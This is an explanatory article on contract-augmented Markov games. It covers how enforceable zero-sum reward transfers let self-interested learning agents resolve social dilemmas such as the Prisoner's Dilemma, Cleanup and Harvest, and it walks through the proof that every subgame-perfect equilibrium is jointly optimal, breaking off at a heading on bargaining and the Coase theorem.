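# Contract-augmented Markov games: how enforceable reward transfers resolve social dilemmas among learning agents

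## Social dilemmas, Markov games and equilibrium

A contract-augmented Markov game models how self-interested agents might cooperate by making binding agreements to transfer reward to one another. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a part of machine learning in which several programs ("agents") share an environment and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Christoffersen, Haupt, Damani and Hadfield-Menell introduced the model in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). Their longer journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

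Such agreements are a remedy for social dilemmas, in which agents who each act in their own interest end up with less total reward than the group could have had. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat gains by taking more fish, but the stock shrinks and all the boats eventually catch less than they would have with restraint. Determining exactly when an agreement resolves a dilemma requires a model of the situation, here a Markov game, and a prediction of what self-interested agents will do in it, here a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

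### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known social dilemma has two agents and one move each. Both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Christoffersen and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row agent's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, from −1 to 0 against a cooperator and from −3 to −2 against a defector. It also lowers the other agent's payoff by 2. So both defect, each acting in its own interest, and their combined payoff is −4, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them −2. Because defection harms the other agent more than it benefits the defector, an agent could transfer more than 1 but less than 2 units of reward to the other in return for cooperation, and both would be better off if the transfer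 were enforced.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the inequalities that make a game of this shape a social dilemma. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, T is the temptation payoff of a lone defector and S is the sucker's payoff of a lone cooperator. The game must satisfy R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, as well as at least one of T > R (called greed) and P > S (called fear). With R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, all of these hold, so greed and fear both give agents a reason to defect. In Stag Hunt only fear does, so an agent has a reason to defect only if its partner might defect too.

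Leibo and colleagues objected that such games treat cooperation as a single act. Conserving a fishery, for example, takes a whole course of conduct, which an agent must first learn to carry out. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. The researchers measured defection by how often an agent fired, since a single shot does not make an agent a defector. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce. Leibo and colleagues called games of this kind sequential social dilemmas, meaning games spread over time in which cooperative and defecting policies, taken as wholes, earn payoffs that satisfy the same inequalities.

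### Markov games

A Markov game is a multi-agent decision process in which the current state and all agents' actions determine rewards and the next state. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in 1953 as a "stochastic game", and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

Play goes as follows. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, for instance the positions of all agents and apples on a grid. Each agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$, all of them simultaneously. The joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ then determines a reward $R_i(s,a)$ for every agent and the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability with which agent $i$ takes each action in each state, and $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is a set of policies, one per agent. The value of $\pi$ to agent $i$ is the discounted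 reward it can expect when play starts from $s$ and everyone follows $\pi$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_i(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, an apple eaten 100 steps from now is worth about 37% as much as one eaten now.

Welfare is the sum of all agents' values:

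$$W^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i^{\pi}(s)$$

A set of policies is jointly optimal if no other set gives higher welfare from the starting state. For a planner who controls every agent and cares only about welfare, finding such a set is an ordinary one-agent problem. Maximizing welfare does not guarantee fairness, because welfare does not depend on how rewards are divided among the agents. Discounting aside, welfare is the same whether one agent eats all hundred apples or the agents share them equally.

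The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with one state. If the two agents play it forever with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, the value to each agent is −10 if both always cooperate and −20 if both always defect.

### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$, the condition is

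$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s_0) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i'.$$

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Nash equilibrium has an important weakness when agents can make each other offers, because an agent's equilibrium policy can be to refuse offers it would gain by accepting. Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate this with Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. One agent's policy is never to clean, whatever it is offered. If, for example, cleaning meant missing apples worth 1 to this agent, and a neighbour could profitably offer it 3, both would gain from a deal. But the neighbour gains nothing by making an offer that will be refused, and the agent loses nothing by its policy of refusing when no offer comes. Neither can gain by changing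 its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the river stays dirty.

The refusal is an empty threat, though. Were the offer of 3 actually on the table, the agent would be 2 better off cleaning. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the inequality above to hold from every state $s$ and not only from $s_0$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \ge V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s) \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ every } \pi_i' \text{ and every state } s.$$

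"Every state" includes states that the policies never reach, such as the one that follows an offer nobody makes. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame-perfect equilibrium in 1965. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he wrote that its purpose was to exclude disequilibrium behaviour in the unreached parts of a game, and conceded that the original definition left some difficulties there. The choice of equilibrium concept is decisive for contracts because agents that turn down every deal can always form a Nash equilibrium around the old, wasteful behaviour. No theorem could therefore show that all Nash equilibria are jointly optimal, but one might show that all subgame-perfect equilibria are.

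Subgame perfection is also demanding for learning agents. A learner improves its behaviour in the states it visits but may behave arbitrarily in the others, which are the only states where subgame perfection requires more than Nash equilibrium. The definition does not imply that training will reach such an equilibrium.

Christoffersen and colleagues also restrict the agents' policies to depend only on the current state. In the usual definition, which Maskin and Tirole (2001) state in full in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, a strategy can depend on the whole history of play, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium after every history. Maskin and Tirole call an equilibrium under the current-state restriction a Markov perfect equilibrium. They defend it partly by arguing that it is the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and often leaves far fewer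 equilibria to choose among.

The restriction changes which outcomes are stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the agents play it forever and remember the past. Each could cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Sticking to this yields $-1/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting yields 0 now and $-2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ from then on, so cooperation is stable whenever $\gamma$ is at least ½. Without memory, only constant defection is stable, because nothing an agent does today can affect what the other does tomorrow. Part of the difficulty of the dilemma therefore comes from assuming that agents forget. Including the last joint action in the state restores their memory. However, even for patient agents with perfect recall, constant defection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and repetition alone doesn't guarantee that they will reach the cooperative one.

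### Cleanup and Harvest

Researchers most often test remedies for sequential dilemmas on two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) named both games and set their standard rules in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both, five agents move around a grid, each seeing a 15-by-15 window of squares, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

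In Cleanup the apples grow in a field, and a river elsewhere on the map supplies the field with water. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the surface. Apple growth falls linearly as the waste builds up and stops altogether at high levels. Every episode opens with the river just past that point, so nobody eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing. It doesn't cost anything directly either, but an agent at the river is not in the field, and the apples it makes possible go to those who are. (Anyone rebuilding the game should follow this description and not the formula in the paper's appendix, a spawn probability of 0.125 times the river's saturation, which taken literally would make a dirtier river grow more apples.)

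In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. The chance per step that an empty spot refills is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. Regrowth therefore takes 20 steps on average with three neighbouring apples and 200 with one. A patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps. The agent that takes an apple gets all of its value, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for everyone who feeds nearby.

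Harvest is based on the "commons game" from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which apples regrow on the same principle but with somewhat different probabilities. Agents in the commons game have a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps. In both of their games, Hughes and colleagues replaced it with a fining beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, so each hit reduces total welfare by 51 apples' worth.

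No one can work out the equilibria of these games by hand, so whether the games are social dilemmas has to be tested empirically. Hughes and colleagues did this by building agents that cooperate and agents that defect. In Cleanup, defectors were unable to clean, and cooperators received a small reward for the group's success. In Harvest, cooperators were barred from gathering where apples were sparse. They then plotted what one more agent would earn by cooperating or defecting, given the number of other cooperators. These plots, known as Schelling diagrams, confirmed that in both games everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but an individual can still do better by defecting. The test also works with language models as players. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), copies of GPT-6-Luna played a variant of Cleanup, some instructed to care about the whole group and others only about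 their own score. This variant also met the conditions of a sequential social dilemma.

Hughes and colleagues trained self-interested agents with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the agents found no socially beneficial outcome in either game. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions tend to precede reward, and in Cleanup agents receive reward in the apple field. As one agent after another learns to stay there, cleaning stops and so does the supply of apples. Having fewer agents doesn't help much. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), purely selfish learners did worst of all the methods compared in a two-agent version of Cleanup.

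When Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an aversion to earning more than others, groups of five reached a high return in Cleanup, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. In this good outcome, some agents clean the river while others eat apples, and a self-interested agent will clean only if it receives some of the apples' value.

An agent in Harvest may take too much because others bear most of the harm, or because the harm comes too late for the agent to connect it with its own actions, and the two problems call for different remedies. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent, alone on a map, learned to harvest sustainably, so delay by itself did not prevent the algorithm from learning restraint. When a group of agents used the same algorithm, they started by moving at random and got better at finding apples for about 900 episodes, but then became so good at it that they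 depleted the stock. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many per episode as when they had moved at random. This suggests that incentives cause most of the overharvesting, though the lone agent also had a smaller map, which may explain some of the difference.

After the collapse, from about episode 1,500, the agents learned to knock one another out of play. Fewer of them were then harvesting at any one time, and returns recovered to slightly above their starting level. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes this as sustainability through excluding competitors rather than through restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents frequently exhausted their apples before the episode ended.

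Details like the beam vary between implementations and change what a result means, so apple counts from different papers are rarely comparable. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam reduces the agent's reward by 1, which makes Cleanup a harsher dilemma than the original. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such environments, has three versions of Harvest, two of them with rooms that agents can defend. In Christoffersen and colleagues' Cleanup, cleaning neither adds to nor reduces an agent's reward. Their Harvest has no punishment beam, so agents cannot fine or banish one another and can save the apples only by eating fewer of them.

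## Setting up a game in which agents can sign contracts

The construction takes any Markov game and adds a negotiation before play begins. If the agents agree to a contract, it changes their rewards for the rest of the game. The original states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same.

### What a contract is

A contract is a rule that assigns a transfer of reward to every state and joint action. If the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ while contract $\theta$ is in force, agent $i$ receives $\theta_i(s,a)$ on top of its ordinary reward. A negative number means that it pays. The transfers must sum to zero:

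$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and joint action } a.$$

A contract can also include a signing transfer $\tau = (\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$, which the agents make once, when they accept the contract. Its entries also sum to zero.

A contract only moves reward between agents, so for any fixed set of policies, welfare (the sum of the agents' rewards) is the same with the contract as without it. A contract can raise welfare only by giving the agents a reason to behave differently. A contractual fine goes to another agent, so it destroys no reward, unlike the fining beam in the standard versions of Cleanup and Harvest.

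Transfer rules vary widely. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), one agent (the Sender) sees more of the environment and gives advice, and another (the Receiver) acts. The Sender proposes a contract that sets a single number $c$, the fraction of the Receiver's reward that goes to the Sender. With $c = 0.2$, a reward of 5 to the Receiver becomes 4 for the Receiver and 1 for the Sender. In the notation above, the Sender's transfer is $c$ times the Receiver's reward, and the Receiver's transfer is the negative of that amount. The contract doesn't change which actions are best for the Receiver, because it shrinks all the Receiver's rewards in the same proportion, but it gives the Sender a stake in the Receiver's success and so a reason to give good advice.

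The contract space $\Theta$ is the set of contracts an agent can propose. It might contain every function that satisfies the zero-sum condition, or only a narrow family such as "a defector pays the other agent $f$", with one contract for each value of $f$.

### The augmented game

The augmented game of Christoffersen and colleagues has a proposal state $p$, an acceptance state $q_\theta$ for each possible offer $\theta$, and a copy of the original game for each contract, plus one copy without a contract. Agent 1 is the proposer, and the other agents are the responders. The symbol $\varnothing$ denotes the absence of a contract.

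| State | Choices | Next state | Reward to agent $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Agent 1 picks $\theta$ from $\Theta$ | $q_\theta$ | 0 |
| $q_\theta$ | Each responder accepts or rejects | $(s_0, \theta)$ if all accept, otherwise $(s_0, \varnothing)$ | $\tau_i$ if all accept, otherwise 0 |
| $(s, \theta)$ | All agents choose $a$ as in the original game | $(s', \theta)$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | $R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$ |
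| $(s, \varnothing)$ | All agents choose $a$ as in the original game | $(s', \varnothing)$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | $R_i(s,a)$ |

Agent 1 first offers a contract, and every other agent accepts or rejects it. If any agent rejects it, they all play the original game. If every agent accepts, the agents make the signing transfer and then play the same game with the contract's transfers added to their rewards at every step. In this basic version, agent 1 makes only one offer, and a signed contract lasts until the end of the game.

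The agents' policies depend only on the current state, which includes whether a contract is in force and what its terms are. An agent can therefore cooperate under one contract and defect under another without remembering past states. A complete policy also specifies how the agent would respond to every possible offer and how it would play under every contract in $\Theta$, including those that nobody will ever propose. Subgame perfection applies to all of these states.

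A responder deciding on an offer compares two values. Accepting is worthwhile if

$$\tau_i + V_i(s_0, \theta) \ge V_i(s_0, \varnothing).$$

The right-hand side is the agent's rejection value, what it expects to earn if the agents play the original game. (The formula treats negotiation as taking no time. If an implementation counts it as ordinary steps, the signing transfer arrives one step before play begins and weighs slightly more, about 1% more at $\gamma = 0.99$.)

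Contracts can be added without rewriting the original game. Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the code that accompanies the paper, does this with wrappers, layers of software between the agents and the environment. During play, such a wrapper passes the agents' actions to the original game, collects the rewards, adds the transfers and returns the result. It also has to show the agents the contract. The lab keeps its contract spaces in a separate file and uses the same Cleanup contract for two implementations of the game, one in which agents see images and another in which they see a list of features. Two easy checks for such a wrapper are that transfers should sum to zero at every step and that a contract with zero transfers should reproduce the original rewards exactly.

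### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the two fines cancel. The payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

The payoffs in each cell still add up to the same total, which ranges from −2 for mutual cooperation to −4 for mutual defection. Only the split in the two mixed cells has changed. The defector used to get 0 and the cooperator −3, but now each gets −1.5.

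That is enough to reverse the incentive to defect. In the original game, defecting raised an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the other agent did. Under the contract, a defecting agent also loses 1.5 whatever the other does, so it ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had cooperated. Cooperation is now dominant, meaning it is the better choice against either move by the other agent.

With a fine of $f$, defecting changes an agent's payoff by $1 - f$, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant. At exactly 1, the agents are indifferent, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. A payment for cooperating has to stay below 2, but a fine has no upper limit. The fine doesn't apply when both agents cooperate, so a fine of 10 leaves them with the same −1 each as a fine of 1.5.

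Working backwards from the end of the game shows why both agents would sign. Under the contract, both cooperate and get −1. Without it, both defect and get −2, which is each agent's rejection value. The responder therefore gains 1 by accepting the offer. The proposer can foresee this, and it also gains 1 from the deal. Subgame perfection rules out refusing every offer, because refusing this one would leave the responder worse off.

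The right to refuse also protects responders from bad contracts. Suppose the proposer offers a contract that fines only the responder. The responder would then cooperate and the proposer would defect, for payoffs of 0 to the proposer and −3 to the responder. The responder does better by refusing and getting −2. To get the responder to sign, the proposer would have to add a signing transfer of 1, which would lower its own payoff to −1, the same as it gets from the two-sided fine without a transfer. The proposer can do better by keeping the two-sided fine and asking the responder for a signing transfer of just under 1, since the responder gains 1 from the deal. The proposer's best offer therefore leads to mutual cooperation, and the efficiency theorem extends this reasoning to Markov games in general.

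### Paying for cleaning

For Cleanup, Christoffersen and colleagues use a contract that pays an agent a fixed amount for each piece of waste it removes, with the other agents sharing the cost. The state shows where the waste is and the actions show who is cleaning, so the transfer depends only on the state and actions, which a contract is allowed to use.

Suppose there are five agents, and an agent that cleans receives 0.4 per piece removed, split equally among the other four. An agent that removes ten pieces earns 4, as much as from eating four apples, and each of the others pays 1. The deal is worthwhile for them if the cleaner river brings them more than one additional apple each. It may well, because no apples grow until somebody cleans, which is also why rejection values are very low.

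Agents keep making this payment while they cooperate, unlike the fine in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the amount matters more. If it is too low, agents still earn more by staying in the apple field, and nobody goes to the river. If it is too high, agents may compete for waste while ripe apples go uneaten. The contract sets only the payment, so the agents have to work out among themselves who cleans and who eats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a four-cell table is enough to determine whether the contract works. Cleanup has far too many states for a table, so the only practical way to find out whether a given payment works is to train agents under it.

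### What enforcement means

Signing a contract doesn't restrict an agent's actions, so an agent that has signed the Prisoner's Dilemma contract can still defect. If it does, the environment transfers 1.5 of that agent's reward to the other agent in the same step, and the defecting agent cannot prevent this. In that sense, as Christoffersen and colleagues explain, nobody can break a contract. Defecting isn't a breach, because the terms specify what happens when an agent defects.

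Human contracts are harder to enforce than those in the augmented game. Someone who violates one may hide the violation, dispute it in court or be unable to pay damages. In the augmented game, the environment has access to every state and action, applies the rule immediately and can lower an agent's reward as far below zero as the contract requires. Christoffersen's *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting* (2024) describes the mechanism as software infrastructure that lets agents commit in advance to changes in their incentives. Outside a simulator, somebody would have to supply that infrastructure, including a reliable record of who did what and control over something the agents value.

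Economists call this kind of arrangement external enforcement. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Watson, Miller and Olsen, 2020) models contracts whose terms can depend only on verifiable outcomes. In effect, everything in the basic augmented game is verifiable.

Players can also make cooperation binding by handing over the decision itself. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in social dilemmas, includes both this approach and contracts. Its mediator mechanism lets players delegate their move to a mediator, which plays for them according to a rule announced in advance, so a player that delegates can no longer defect. Under its contract mechanism, players choose their own moves and agree on additional payoffs, which take effect only if all of them accept. They can still defect after signing, but they then incur a penalty.

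### Contracts during play

In the basic game, the agents negotiate once, before taking any actions. An appendix to *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* extends the game so that agents can propose, replace or cancel contracts during play.

One way to write such a game is to let the state carry two contracts, the one in force, $\theta$, and the one on offer, $\theta'$. Either can be empty. At each step the agents choose their ordinary actions and receive $R_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a)$. If there is an offer on the table, they also respond to it, and the contract in force at the next step is

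$$\theta_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \theta'_t & \text{if all agents accept} \\ \theta_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If no contract is in force, an accepted offer starts one. If a contract is already in force, the accepted offer replaces it, and any signing transfer in the new contract is made at that point. An agent can propose cancelling the current contract by offering the empty contract. If an agent refuses an offer, the existing contract stays in force, or the agents continue without one if they had none. The basic game is the special case in which an agent can make an offer only once, at the start.

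Under the rule, every agent must agree to cancel a contract, as well as to sign it. If one agent could cancel alone, it could collect a signing transfer and withdraw at the next step, so the others would have little reason to offer the transfer.

In the basic game, a responder that refuses a contract plays the original game to the end. In the general version, where agents can negotiate during play, a responder that refuses remains under whatever contract is already in force, which might be better or worse for it than having none. It may also expect another offer later. An agent can therefore have a good reason to refuse a deal it would have accepted as a final offer.

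How much the agents gain from this flexibility depends on the contract space. If a contract can refer to every state, it can set different terms for a filthy river and a clean one at the start, so the agents have less need to renegotiate. Agents limited to contracts with a single price per piece of waste might want to change that price as the river gets cleaner. Flexibility also gives the agents a larger game to learn. With ten possible contracts, the basic game contains 11 copies of the original, one for each contract and one for none. The general version also keeps track of the pending offer, which has 12 possibilities (any of the ten contracts, a cancellation or no offer), making up to 132 copies.

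Watson, Miller and Olsen study long-term contracts that hold until the parties renegotiate them. They find that in a wide variety of settings, the best contract has special terms for the current period and one fixed set of terms for all later periods. The parties renegotiate to that same contract in each new period, so the fixed terms take effect only if a later negotiation fails. In their model, the parties choose a contract jointly and divide the gains according to bargaining power, while in the basic augmented game one agent makes an offer that the others can only accept or refuse.

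## The efficiency theorem and its proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested proposer offers a contract under which both agents cooperate. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* proves that self-interest leads to the best joint outcome in every fully observed Markov game, provided the proposer has a wide enough choice of contracts.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that all subgame-perfect equilibria of the basic augmented game, which has a single offer before play begins, are jointly optimal. It assumes full observation, meaning that every agent sees the whole state and that a contract can depend on the state and on everyone's actions. It also assumes that the contract space contains every zero-sum transfer rule whose transfers stay within some bound, which has to be large compared with the rewards in the game.

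Let $W^*$ be the highest welfare that any set of policies achieves in the original game from the starting state $s_0$. Let $U_i$ be agent $i$'s payoff in the augmented game, including the signing transfer and all later transfers, and treat negotiation as taking no time. Then in every subgame-perfect equilibrium

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i = W^*.$$

The equation determines the agents' total reward but not how it is divided among them. The agents need not sign a contract if they would behave optimally without one.

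### Some equilibria or all of them

Many results in game theory show only that some equilibrium is efficient, as with cooperation between patient agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Anyone relying on such a result needs another reason to expect agents to reach that equilibrium.

Stag Hunt has this problem even in a single round. Suppose either agent can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 2, while catching the stag takes both agents and gives them 4 each. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0. If each expects the other to hunt the stag, both do, and welfare is 8. If each expects the other to hunt hares, both do, and welfare is 4. Neither can gain by switching alone, so both outcomes are equilibria.

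Theorem 3.1 is the stronger claim, because it covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Once the agents can sign contracts, no such equilibrium ends with both of them hunting hares. If they would both hunt hares after a refusal, the proposer makes an offer that the other agent accepts, and they hunt the stag. The proof starts from an arbitrary equilibrium and uses the proposer's payoff to show that welfare cannot be below $W^*$.

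### The most a proposer can earn

Any subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game specifies how the agents would play without a contract, so it gives each agent a rejection value $v_i = V_i(s_0, \varnothing)$. Policies depend only on the current state, and states in the copy of the game without a contract do not record the refused offer. Each $v_i$ is therefore the same whichever offer the responders refuse.

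A responder won't sign for less than its rejection value. Transfers only move reward around, so the agents together can earn at most $W^*$. Whatever the proposer earns comes out of that total after the responders have received at least their rejection values:

$$U_1 \le W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} v_i.$$

If the responders refuse, every agent gets its rejection value, and these values also add up to at most $W^*$.

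In the Prisoner's Dilemma, optimal welfare is −2 and the responder's rejection value is −2, so the proposer can earn at most −2 − (−2) = 0, which is what a lone defector gets in the original game.

### A contract that forces the best policy

To reach this ceiling, the proposer needs a contract that brings about jointly optimal play. A forcing contract does this by fining any departure from a prescribed policy heavily enough that nobody departs.

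The first ingredient is a jointly optimal set of policies $\pi^*$ that prescribes one definite action for every agent in every state. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, such a set always exists, because a planner maximising welfare never needs to randomise. Let $d_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ takes any action other than the prescribed one and 0 if it complies. Under the contract, a departing agent pays a fine $F$, which the other agents share equally:

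$$\theta_i(s,a) = -F d_i + \frac{F}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} d_j.$$

These transfers sum to zero. When there are two agents, $F = 1.5$ and the prescribed action is cooperation, they are the transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma contract already described.

In a longer game, a large enough fine still deters departures, but it has to outweigh everything an agent might gain by departing, including gains that come much later. An agent that stops cleaning the river in Cleanup may collect plenty of apples for hundreds of steps. It might also depart to steer the others into states where they would depart too and owe it fines.

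To see how large, suppose every reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. An agent that always complies never pays a fine, so it can guarantee itself at least $-R/(1-\gamma)$. In equilibrium, then, no agent's value falls below that amount in any state. All the agents together can earn at most $nR/(1-\gamma)$, so no single agent can expect more than $(2n-1)R/(1-\gamma)$. By departing now, an agent can therefore gain at most $2R$ in this step and $2n\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards, before the fine. These add up to no more than $2nR/(1-\gamma)$, and it follows that any fine satisfying

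$$F > \frac{2nR}{1-\gamma}$$

makes compliance the only equilibrium under the contract. The word "only" matters for a theorem about all equilibria. If the agents might also settle on some wasteful behaviour after signing, the proposer couldn't count on the contract to deliver $W^*$.

For five agents, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a fine of just over 1,000 apples for a single wrong move. This figure is conservative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated forever at $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives 120, although any fine above 1 works. The excess makes no difference in equilibrium, because nobody deviates and so nobody pays the fine. But the contract space has to include such fines, so the theorem requires transfers up to a large bound.

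### Reaching the ceiling

Under the forcing contract, agent $i$ earns $V_i^{\pi^*}(s_0)$ from play. The proposer can then use signing transfers to bring each responder to exactly its rejection value:

$$\tau_i = v_i - V_i^{\pi^*}(s_0) \quad \text{for } i = 2, \dots, n.$$

On signing, a responder that would do better under the contract than without it pays the difference, and one that would do worse receives compensation. The proposer collects or pays the balance and ends up with $W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} v_i$, the most it can earn.

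In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 from cooperating under the fine, and the responder's rejection value is −2. The responder's signing transfer is therefore −2 − (−1) = −1, so it pays the proposer 1. The proposer finishes with −1 + 1 = 0 and the responder with −1 − 1 = −2. If they repeat the game forever at $\gamma = 0.9$, all these values are ten times as large, so the payment rises to 10 and the proposer still ends up with 0.

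A single contract can include signing transfers both to and from the proposer. In a hypothetical five-agent Cleanup, the best policy has the proposer and two other agents eat 100 apples each (after discounting) while the remaining two clean and eat nothing. Without a contract, each agent would get 10. The proposer asks each of the other two eaters for 90 and gives each cleaner 10. All four responders end up with 10, and the proposer gets 100 + 180 − 20 = 260, which equals the optimal welfare of 300 minus the responders' total rejection value of 40. The outcome is efficient but extremely unequal, and the cleaners keep working for so little because the contract fines them if they stop.

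If a contract produces welfare $W$, the responders must still receive at least their rejection values, so the proposer can keep at most $W - \sum_{i=2}^{n} v_i$. Any welfare lost to inefficient play lowers this maximum by the same amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract under which only one agent cooperates produces welfare of −3, which limits the proposer to −1. Mutual defection produces −4 and limits the proposer to −2.

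### What happens at a tie

At the ceiling, a responder gets as much by accepting as by refusing. Subgame perfection allows an indifferent agent to do either, so the proof must cover the case where the responder refuses. The table shows the outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the proposer offers the 1.5 fine and asks for different payments on signing.

| Payment to the proposer | Responder's payoff if it signs | Responder's choice | Proposer's payoff |
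|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Accepts | −1 |
| 0.9 | −1.9 | Accepts | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | −1.99 | Accepts | −0.01 |
| 1 | −2 | Indifferent | 0 if it accepts, −2 if it refuses |
| 1.1 | −2.1 | Refuses | −2 |

Suppose the responder refuses every offer that leaves it indifferent, such as a payment of exactly 1. The proposer would then ask for slightly less, but it would prefer 0.999 to 0.99, 0.9999 to 0.999, and so on. No payment below 1 is the best one, so the proposer would have no optimal choice and there would be no equilibrium.

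The ultimatum game has the same structure. A proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Osborne (2004) shows in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* that if the responder rejects only an offer of zero, the proposer has no optimal offer. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts. The Prisoner's Dilemma with contracts amounts to an ultimatum game over 2 units of reward, the difference between welfare of −2 and −4.

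The general argument covers ties and inefficient contracts together. Suppose that some subgame-perfect equilibrium leaves the proposer below its ceiling by an amount $g > 0$. The proposer could instead offer the forcing contract with signing transfers that leave each responder $g/(2(n-1))$ above its rejection value. Each responder would strictly gain by accepting, so it would accept. (With more than one responder, this assumes that each votes as if its own vote were decisive.) The proposer would give away $g/2$ in total and still be $g/2$ better off, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The proposer therefore earns exactly $W^* - \sum_{i=2}^{n} v_i$ in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The responders get at least their rejection values, so total welfare is at least $W^*$. It cannot exceed $W^*$, so it equals $W^*$, which completes the proof.

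In Stag Hunt, the theorem gives welfare of 8 whatever the agents would do without a contract. If they would both hunt hares, the responder's rejection value is 2, and the proposer can earn 8 − 2 = 6 by offering a contract that sets a fine above 2 for hunting hares and has the responder pay 2 on signing. If they would both hunt the stag anyway, the responder's rejection value is 4, and the proposer can earn only 4, which it already gets without a contract.

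Software often limits the proposer to a grid of possible payments, and then a best offer exists even if the responder refuses when indifferent. In *Subgame Perfect Application*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham find that in the ultimatum game with whole units of money, the proposer offers either 0 or 1, depending on how the responder treats an offer of 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payments in steps of 0.1, the proposer would ask for 1 or 0.9, and both agents would cooperate either way. The grid becomes a problem only when it is so coarse that no payment leaves both sides better off.

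People don't play the ultimatum game the way the equilibrium predicts. Osborne describes the first laboratory test, with 42 economics students in Cologne in the late 1970s. The proposers demanded 65% of the money on average, and 69% when they repeated the experiment a week later. Responders turned down almost a fifth of the offers. Some people may care about how the money is divided, or may follow habits from everyday life, where a reputation for refusing bad offers is useful. Such responders might also refuse a contract that leaves them barely better off. The theorem assumes that agents care only about their own reward, an objective that a designer can give to a learning agent but not to a person.

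### Bargaining and the Coase theorem

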